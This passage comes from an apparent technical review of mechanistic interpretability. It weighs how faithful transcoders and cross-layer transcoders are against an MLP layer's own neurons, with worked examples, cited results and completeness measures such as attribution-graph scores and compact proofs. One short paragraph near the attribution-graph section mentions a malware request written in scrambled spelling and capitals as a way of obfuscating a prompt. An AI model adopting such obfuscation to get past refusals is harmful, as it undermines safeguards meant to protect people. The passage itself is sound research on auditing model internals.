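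An ordinary sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the vector it writes. This penalty is about 1.74 for this arrangement and 3 for the faithful transcoder, so it favors the unfaithful one. A penalty that counts active latents is 5 for this arrangement and 3 for the faithful transcoder, which removes that advantage. Olah found that his count-like penalty helped significantly. He also suggests penalizing the size of each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which in this example would total 9 for the unfaithful transcoder and 3 for the faithful one.

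Superposition also means that a perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other features. Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large singular value, for the active feature, and nine small ones, for the other features that share its neurons. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along each of its main directions.) The nine small ones are interference, a side effect of sharing neurons, and a good transcoder should ignore them. If each were a fifth of the large one, a transcoder that captured the feature perfectly would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.04}$, or 0.86, with the layer's Jacobian. In a real layer, nobody knows how much of a mismatch comes from interference and how much from the transcoder's mistakes.

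Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues makes this picture more plausible. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the Sparse Transformer's middle layer, which has eight times as many. The smaller layer had a normalized squared error of 0.078, and each of its neurons drew mostly on about 150 of the original ones. Someone analyzing only the smaller layer would learn more from a transcoder that recovered the original sparse neurons than from one that copied every slope of the smaller layer.

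*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Jacobians in an 18-layer language model and found, worryingly, that transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they grew. If that holds up, a wider transcoder can reconstruct the layer's output more accurately while matching its mechanism less well. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents (L0). But that limit doesn't depend on width, so it doesn't explain a decline with size. Sparsity doesn't fully explain the mismatch either, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a layer's own neurons, kept sparse, matched the layer's Jacobian better than transcoders did in the late layers of Gemma 3 models.

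Lindsey and colleagues had more success with a replacement whose units each apply a matrix to the input when active, instead of writing along one fixed direction. At the same L0, its Jacobians were substantially closer to the original layer's. The comparison favors the new design to some extent, because its Jacobians can have a much higher rank than its L0. A unit that applies a rank-512 matrix also leaves more to explain than one that writes a single vector.

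Some researchers suspect that transcoders split a computation into too many small pieces. For addition, transcoders learned latents for single cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers geometrically, in a way that would let simple transformations add them. If so, the transcoder has replaced a general rule with a lookup table. Some of the latents may still reflect how the model itself adds, though. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that some of their important addition latents respond to number pairs in patterns similar to those of neurons in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study of addition.

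### One layer at a time

Olah partially answers this question. A transcoder for a single layer reads the model's real activations and must predict the layer's real output using only one nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list in very different ways, but if they had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. A full set of transcoders is similarly constrained because it must match the model at every layer.

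This limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can depart from the model's, but the two can still differ within a layer. The absolute-value transcoder had to match only a single layer, and it still memorized $p$. Allowing only one nonlinear step also constrains a dictionary less when it has millions of latents, because a wide enough layer can approximate almost any continuous function. Ameisen and colleagues hope that broad training data and layer-by-layer targets reduce the problem, but they say that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism.

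They therefore tested for this, mostly on the same 18-layer model. On each prompt, they first corrected the replacement so that it agreed exactly with the original, then disturbed both in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40 percent of the squared length of the original's change. The disagreement grew considerably over the following layers, and larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

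Their tests of individual latents went better. They removed one latent at a time and measured the effect on later ones, and the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. But setting latents to zero was often not enough to change the model's answers, so they had to use negative multiples of the latents' normal activations. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism. The method also nearly guarantees that direct connections come out as predicted, so the more informative tests are of indirect effects, where one latent changes a second and the second changes a third.

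### Circuits that skip a step

Most of these tests used cross-layer transcoders, which relax the constraint that Olah relies on, because their latents can also write to later layers. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. The dictionary must still match every layer's output, but latents belonging to earlier layers can now supply it.

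Ameisen and colleagues adopted cross-layer transcoders because models often repeat and strengthen the same signal over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. In one comparison, the average path from input to prediction fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer version showed none of this, so its shorter account is wrong if the model really works that way.

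Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, reproduced the problem in a model with a known mechanism. They set the weights by hand so that two MLP layers compute whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

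and the second has one, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and the answer is 1. Otherwise the answer is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs with a strong enough sparsity penalty reconstructed both layers perfectly, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was zero. But none of its second-layer latents ever activated. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, recovered both steps of the computation.

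A shortcut of this kind is easy to write down. The latent

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((a-b) + (c-d) - 3\big)$$

equals 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. Three more latents, with the signs of the two brackets changed, cover the other cases where both pairs differ. Together the four latents give the final answer in one step.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty on a latent depends on the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Two latents that each write a vector of norm 1 to a different layer have a total norm of 2, but a single latent that writes such vectors to both layers has a norm of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. For sixteen layers, the total is 16 with separate latents and 4 with a single latent. Designs that only count active latents don't penalize the extra vectors.

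### Does the difference matter?

Readers of an early online version objected that the shortcut gives the right answer on every possible input. One asked for inputs where the two models disagree, and cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Another pointed out that one layer can compute this function, and asked whether the missing step matters.

The four-latent shortcut above partly limits that objection. It agrees with the original for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, so testing ordinary variations would not reveal the difference. But at $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The models also react differently to an intervention. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), erasing the first neuron's result before the second layer reads it changes the original's answer from 1 to 0. According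 to the shortcut, the answer should stay at 1, since nothing passes through that step. Researchers use these accounts to decide which internal signals to watch or suppress, so it matters if an account fails under intervention, even when all its ordinary predictions are right.

The evidence from real language models is suggestive but much weaker. In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, whereas ordinary transcoders trained under matched conditions had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer transcoder attributed predictions almost entirely to the first two layers, while ordinary transcoders attributed them about equally to all layers. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would a faithful cross-layer transcoder, because it is meant to represent a lasting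 signal once, at the layer where it first appears. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different developers, so other differences between them may have contributed.

Their most detailed example is the MIT software license, in which Gemma predicts "sell" after a list of verbs. Ordinary transcoders attributed this partly to latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The same latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart that the researchers could find, and its account looked like pure memorization. The experiment shows that these latents affect the prediction, which favors the ordinary transcoders. But it covers only one passage, and the cross-layer dictionary may have missed a feature there. Without a known mechanism, the researchers also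 could not rule out that the model uses a shallow lookup and that the ordinary transcoders added the extra steps.

The suggested remedies are also largely untested. Penalizing a latent separately for each layer it writes to would remove the advantage of using one latent for several layers, but one reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Limiting each latent to the next few layers would rule out the longest shortcuts, though a latent could still skip steps within its range. A more direct check is to block the signal between two layers in the original model. If the later layer only strengthens a signal that the earlier one has already written, the behavior should largely survive. If the behavior doesn't survive, the later layer was using an intermediate result, and a dictionary that shows no such step misrepresents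 the mechanism.

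## What do dictionary features add to the layer's own neurons?

The neurons of an MLP layer are its mechanism, so their weights and activations describe the layer with no reconstruction error and no extra training. A dictionary is worth using only if it describes the layer with fewer active units, or with units that are easier to understand, without losing too much of the computation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with those models' own neurons. They found that many of the most active latents were near copies of single neurons. This reopened the question of what dictionaries add, which had once seemed settled in their favor because many neurons are polysemantic.

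### Latents that match a neuron

All these models have gated layers, in which a neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

Here $g+u$ is the dot product of the input with $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$, and $g-u$ is its dot product with $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. A neuron's strongly positive activations therefore come from inputs along the sum of its two input vectors, and its strongly negative ones from inputs along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, each with one input direction and one output direction, so the 10,240 neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 signed neurons.

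They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same signed neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. This standard is lenient, because a latent that mixed two perpendicular neurons equally would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and would pass. In most of the transcoders, however, the matching latents form a distinct cluster, so the count doesn't depend heavily on the cut-off.

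The table gives results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a cut-off of 0.6.

| Model | Neuron features, share of latents | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (131,072 latents) | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13% | 38% |

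Neuron features are a minority of the latents but account for most of the activations, because they are active more than ten times as often as the other latents. They make up a larger share of the latents in larger Gemma models, at least partly because those models have more neurons while the transcoders' width stays the same.

At a cut-off of 0.7, neuron features account for 14 to 59 percent of activations, averaged over the second half of each model. The share is above half for 7 of the 13 transcoders. It is usually lower in the first half of the model. For one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, it averages 22 percent in the first half and 53 percent in the second.

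A neuron feature is an inexact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, even though the researchers counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 strongest. The feature may therefore isolate one of the neuron's meanings, which would be an improvement on the neuron. The paper's title calls these features "neurons in disguise", which leaves out this possibility.

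### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of the outer products of each active latent's decoder and encoder directions. This let Shabalin and Piotrowski split the sum into one part from neuron features and another from all other latents, and compare each part with the layer's Jacobian.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The transcoder's neuron features alone scored the same, while its other latents alone scored about 0.05. Elsewhere in the paper, the full scores for different transcoders on this layer range from 0.20 to 0.30. The late layers of six Gemma 3 transcoders showed the same pattern. Using as many of the layer's own strongest neurons as there were active latents gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders'.

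Comparing latents with the layer's strongest neurons favors the neurons, because their contributions are terms of the layer's own Jacobian. The test is less obviously unfair to latents that don't copy a single neuron. Suppose a latent reads and writes an even mixture of ten active neurons. The neurons' input vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are their output vectors. The latent's contribution then has the same cosine with the layer's Jacobian as a copy of any one of the ten neurons, because it overlaps each of their ten terms by a tenth. So spreading a feature over several neurons doesn't by itself explain why individual latents score badly.

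But the test covers only first-order behavior, meaning how the output responds to very small changes in the input. A latent for a particular phrase could write the correct vector whenever the phrase appears and still get this response wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not systematically test faithfulness under larger interventions.

One of their case studies did use interventions, but the result is less clear-cut. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely match the output direction of one of the neurons, and the other 24 match only moderately.

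| Latents removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 moderate matches | no noticeable change |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 moderate matches are probably artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the other 63 causes a further drop of 45 points, which shouldn't happen if they do nothing. More likely, each group can partly make up for the loss of the other.

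There is little evidence about cross-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two and found that latents that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less well, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the worry that such latents take shortcuts, but the researchers call the result preliminary and did not test whether the latents were faithful.

### Which latents recur between training runs

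Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether this is also true of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 latents active on each token. They counted a latent as recurring if a second run had a latent whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur | Share of these that match a neuron |
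|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Only about 22,000 of a million latents recur, which is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that wider transcoders will find many more consistent features. But the two numbers are close partly by coincidence, since fewer than half of the recurring latents in the widest transcoder match a neuron. Going from 256,000 to a million latents added only 1,600 recurring ones, which is better evidence that widening the transcoder no longer helps.

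The training method may explain some of the disagreement between runs. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoders of neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions. The encoders of the other latents stayed closer to theirs, with a median cosine of 0.48 and many above 0.8. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as a sign that these latents are somewhat arbitrary.

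It also makes the test between seeds harder to pass. Suppose two runs learn the same direction for a latent, but each encoder also keeps part of its own random start. If the three directions are perpendicular and each encoder has a cosine of $c$ with its start, the two encoders have a cosine of

$$1 - c^2$$

with each other. When $c$ is 0.48, this is 0.77, and the latent counts as recurring. When $c$ is 0.8, it is only 0.36, and the latent counts as unstable even though both runs learned the same thing. Any value of $c$ above about 0.55 makes it fail.

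JumpReLU transcoders are an exception to the claim that transcoders reliably learn little besides neurons, so the claim holds at most for the TopK training the researchers used. In the one JumpReLU transcoder whose starting weights they saved, most live latents had moved well away from those weights. With 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred between JumpReLU runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 latents were therefore stable without matching any neuron, and the researchers leave them unexplained. Recurring latents aren't random leftovers, but they could still be unfaithful, since two runs can learn the same shortcut.

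How a transcoder is initialized also affects how many neuron features it has. When the researchers started each latent's TopK encoder at a neuron's input direction, with a little noise, the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. In a similar comparison, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose only from 0.195 to 0.209. Latents can therefore use very different input directions with similar reconstruction error, so the number of neuron features partly depends on how training began.

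### Keeping only the strongest neurons

If the best latents resemble neurons, using the neurons themselves may be simpler. Shabalin and Piotrowski prune the layer to its 32, 64 or 128 strongest signed neurons on each token and correct the output with one trained linear map. These pruned layers do better than transcoders on KL divergence but worse on FVU.

The correction is small. For Gemma 3 4B, it is a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, or about 6.6 million numbers per layer, while the encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 262,000 latents contain about 1.3 billion. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input, and then a further correction for each neuron, lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence.

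The researchers infer that some of the variance transcoders explain is irrelevant to the model's behavior. This is plausible, but only the neurons were corrected with a linear map trained on KL divergence, and a fair comparison would give the transcoders the same correction. Even so, a dictionary's lower FVU than the neurons' is weak evidence that it captures more of what matters to the model's behavior.

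### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers often use dictionaries to find circuits, and earlier comparisons suggested that circuits made of neurons would be much larger than those made of dictionary features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that those comparisons used the wrong units. Some used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of its hidden activations, but only the hidden activations are special coordinates for the layer.

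They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must be singular. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average activations. Circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons, out of about 459,000 at each token position, preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated it. Circuits made of latents from sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

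The method also worked on a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

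This is good evidence that a few neurons can control a particular behavior. It doesn't show that people can understand those neurons, since a polysemantic neuron can belong to a circuit for verbs and also have unrelated functions. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

An older result favored dictionaries. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 predicts a year later than one given in the text. In one MLP layer, a handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. The transcoder did better only with fewer than about 24 units. The two results may differ because GPT-2's layers aren't gated. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may fit in more features without making their activations less sparse.

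### Are neurons as easy to interpret?

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the tests normally used on dictionaries on the neurons themselves. The table shows results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The explanation test measures how accurately written descriptions predict a unit's activity, and the concept test measures how accurately a few units identify known concepts. For the last column, one of the researchers looked at 50 units of each kind and judged how many had a clear meaning.

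| Units | Variance explained | Explanation test | Concept test | Clear meaning, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 10 strongest neurons per token | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 18 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 15 |
| Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 27 |
| Neurons with random weights | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 | not tested |

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer very limited advantages over neurons. The automatic tests are a weak basis for that conclusion, because an untrained network scores almost as well as a trained one, and on the concept test the untrained network beats the ten strongest neurons. The human judgments clearly favor the transcoder, although 16 of its 27 clear latents responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. These judgments are also only suggestive, because they came from one person and a small sample.

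The study also compared the output directions of the transcoder's 16,384 latents with those of the neurons. About 66 percent of the latents had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, and 3.2 percent had a similarity above 0.9 with at least one. These results are consistent with Shabalin and Piotrowski, who also found that most latents match no neuron. Their percentages for matched latents are larger because they count activations, and the best-matched latents are active most often.

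Latents that match no neuron could be real features spread over many neurons, since an even mixture of 12 perpendicular neurons has a cosine of only 0.29 with each. They could also be artifacts of the transcoder, and Ye and colleagues couldn't tell which. Or they could be bad copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B with the same number of neurons. Its FVU was only 0.023, but about 27 percent of the original neurons had no match in the trained layer. When the trained layer had a quarter as many neurons, about 94 percent of the originals had no match.

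### What transcoders find that neurons lack

Neurons are easiest to interpret when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations, as would be expected if neurons are polysemantic.

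A case study of the word "red" shows how a transcoder can separate such mixtures. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is specific to red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to many colors, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has two latents whose strongest activations are all on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output directions has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with one latent's output direction, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron.

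This is what a dictionary should do if the layer represents "red" in superposition. But the example covers only one word in one layer, and the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same model learned only neuron features there. One of those features mixed "red" with "transparent", as its neuron did.

Broader evidence comes from a test of 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, the researchers found the single latent or signed neuron in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 percent of the chosen transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. But groups of eight neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly, so the information was present but spread over several neurons.

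The result depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 percent with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6 percent with an ordinary TopK one. It is also unclear whether the model uses a separate feature for each pair, because common pairs are useful to a sparse dictionary whether or not the layer treats them as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the model represents these features.

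Transcoders may add most in early layers, where neuron features are less common and where the researchers suspect neurons are more polysemantic. Their main results come from dense models, in which every neuron in a layer is available on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some groups of neurons on each token, but they have far more neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, 20.1 percent of the chosen neurons passed the word-pair test. One layer of another, Qwen 3.5 35B, has 131,584 neurons, and a transcoder trained on it matched only 26 percent of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer, which in practice rules out transcoders for most mixture-of-experts models.

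## What stricter tests of completeness have been tried?

FVU and loss recovered give a layer's own neurons a perfect score, so neither measures how much of the layer people understand. Researchers have tried to do better by replacing latents with written explanations, tracing predictions back to reconstruction errors, proving guarantees about a model's accuracy, and splitting up the weights.

### Replacing latents with their explanations

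Bricken and colleagues suggested testing a dictionary's explanations along with its latents. A language model first writes an explanation of each latent, such as "active on Arabic script". A second model, the simulator, uses the explanation to predict how active the latent will be on a given text. Researchers feed these predictions into the dictionary's decoder in place of the real activations and measure how much the original model's loss rises.

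If the loss hardly rose, the explanations would account for nearly all of the layer's contribution to prediction on that kind of text. A high loss-recovered score shows much less, because latents that nobody understands count toward it. But passing this test would not prove that the explanations are mechanistically faithful. A simulator trained on a lot of language can predict when a latent activates without any account of how the layer computes that activation, and the decoder's directions would remain unexplained.

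Cost was the main obstacle. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating a single 4,096-token context for a layer with 100,000 latents would cost 12,500 to 25,000 dollars. The simulator has to process the context once for each latent, or about 410 million tokens, which works out to 3 to 6 cents per thousand tokens. A reliable measurement would need many contexts.

Paulo and Belrose ran a version of this test that needed less compute, on their transcoder for one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Their simulator was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and it predicted activations only for the last token of each text. Even so, covering 32,768 latents on 10,000 texts required more than 327 million predictions. The rewritten model did about as badly as one with the layer's output set to zero.

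Most of the damage came from false positives. Only 32 latents should be active on a token, but the simulator rejected only around 80 percent of the inactive ones, which left about 6,500 false positives. Rejecting 99 percent would still leave about 327, ten times the number of latents that should be active. To average fewer than one, the simulator would have to reject 99.997 percent.

Paulo and Belrose tried to correct this by rescaling each latent's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations. This removed many false alarms but also switched off many latents that should have been active. Without the rescaling, simulating even 20 percent of the latents spoiled the model's performance.

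These results count against the explanations more than against the transcoder, which did better with its real activations. Each explanation was a single sentence based on texts where the latent was active, so the explainer had little evidence about where the latent is inactive. A stronger simulator with more detailed explanations would probably do better.

A newer method generates a new description for each activation instead of one fixed explanation per latent. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Omitting anything important from the description should make the reconstruction worse. However, a description can support a good reconstruction without being true. The descriptions contained false claims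 about the input text, and further training did not make these less frequent.

### Tracing a prediction back to the errors

Ameisen and colleagues measure incompleteness on one prompt at a time with an attribution graph, a map of how the model arrived at its prediction. The graph describes a version of the model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers and corrections are added for the transcoders' errors. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the likely next tokens, and the corrections, called error nodes. The weight of an edge is the amount that one node adds to another's input.

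An error node feeds later nodes but has no inputs, because the transcoder doesn't show what produced the error. A researcher tracing a prediction backward has to stop at any error node they reach.

To measure how much influence comes from error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other is

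$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and $B$ adds up paths of every length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores based on this. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the prediction that run entirely through latents. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that come from latents or embeddings instead of errors, with nodes weighted by their influence on the prediction.

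Suppose a token activates latent Q, Q activates latent P, and P produces the prediction. Errors supply 10 percent of Q's input, 30 percent of P's, and 20 percent of the prediction's. The influence on the prediction is then 0.8 for P and $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ for Q, and the prediction itself counts as 1. The scores are

$$\text{replacement} = 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.50,$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.56 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.8 + 0.56} \approx 0.79.$$

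Completeness gives credit for each well-explained step, while one bad step lowers the replacement score for the whole path.

On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. All four scores were measured on graphs pruned to their most influential nodes, which lowers them. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although the dictionaries explained only 70 to 80 percent of the variance.

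Shorter paths may explain most of the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score. If every step had the completeness reported above, paths of the average lengths, 2.3 and 3.7 steps, would give replacement scores of $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the real ones. A cross-layer transcoder would also score higher if it skipped a step that the model really takes.

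The scores can also conflict with other measures of quality. In a 2025 joint review of circuit research by five organizations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to preserve the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the FVU hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The team also found that skip connections lowered reconstruction error without generally improving the replacement score, perhaps because these connections pass on errors from earlier layers.

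Training the dictionaries takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. Building a graph takes much less compute. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

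### Why a graph can't judge a whole layer

A perfect score would prove only that reconstruction errors had no influence on one prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected model matches the original only on the prompt it was built for, because the corrections are specific to that prompt. On another prompt, the model may use features that the dictionary lacks. Lindsey and colleagues' review compares the graphs to execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

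Averaging over prompts helps only partly. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 short prompts, too few to reveal much about features active on one token in a million. The dictionary can also do worst on rare inputs. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused the request, but the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal-related latents. An auditor would especially want an explanation in a case like this.

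The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. A graph of the active latents doesn't normally show this suppression, and the omission doesn't lower either score.

Researchers could judge a single MLP layer by adding up the influence of its error nodes over a large and varied sample of text. Even then, a transcoder that copied every neuron would have no error nodes, so it would score 1 on both measures without explaining anything.

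### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof can cover every possible input instead of a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. They used explanations of these models to prove that the models' accuracy was at least a certain level.

With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are about 16.8 million inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the calculation is long and requires no understanding of the model. An explanation can shorten the calculation. For example, if the weights show that attention always favors larger numbers, one argument covers many inputs at once.

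The proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Suppose the explained part of the computation puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every other answer. If the unexplained part can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the model must be right. If the researchers can show only that the reduction is at most 6 points, they can't count that input as correct, even if the real reduction is 0.5.

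An incomplete explanation gives a weaker guarantee or requires a longer proof. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Proof length and tightness together are a promising measure of completeness because they can be measured without a list of true features.

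The main difficulty is that small, unstructured errors add up. A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically sum to about 0.3, but a proof that can't use the signs must allow for a sum of 10. The problem gets worse when several weight matrices are multiplied together. These models also had only one attention layer and no MLP layer, so the proofs avoided the nonlinearity that makes MLP layers hard to explain.

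### An MLP layer that calculates an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to an MLP layer. The paper's one-layer transformer adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$.

The model represents $a$ by $\cos \omega a$ and $\sin \omega a$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, each a whole multiple of $2\pi/p$. Attention adds the representations of $a$ and $b$. By a standard identity,

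$$\cos \omega a + \cos \omega b = 2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},$$

and the sines add up in the same way, with a sine as the last factor. Write $r$ for $2\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)$ and $s$ for $\omega(a+b)$. Neuron $i$ combines the two sums with its own phase $\varphi_i$, so its activation is approximately

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r\cos(\tfrac{s}{2} - \varphi_i)\big).$$

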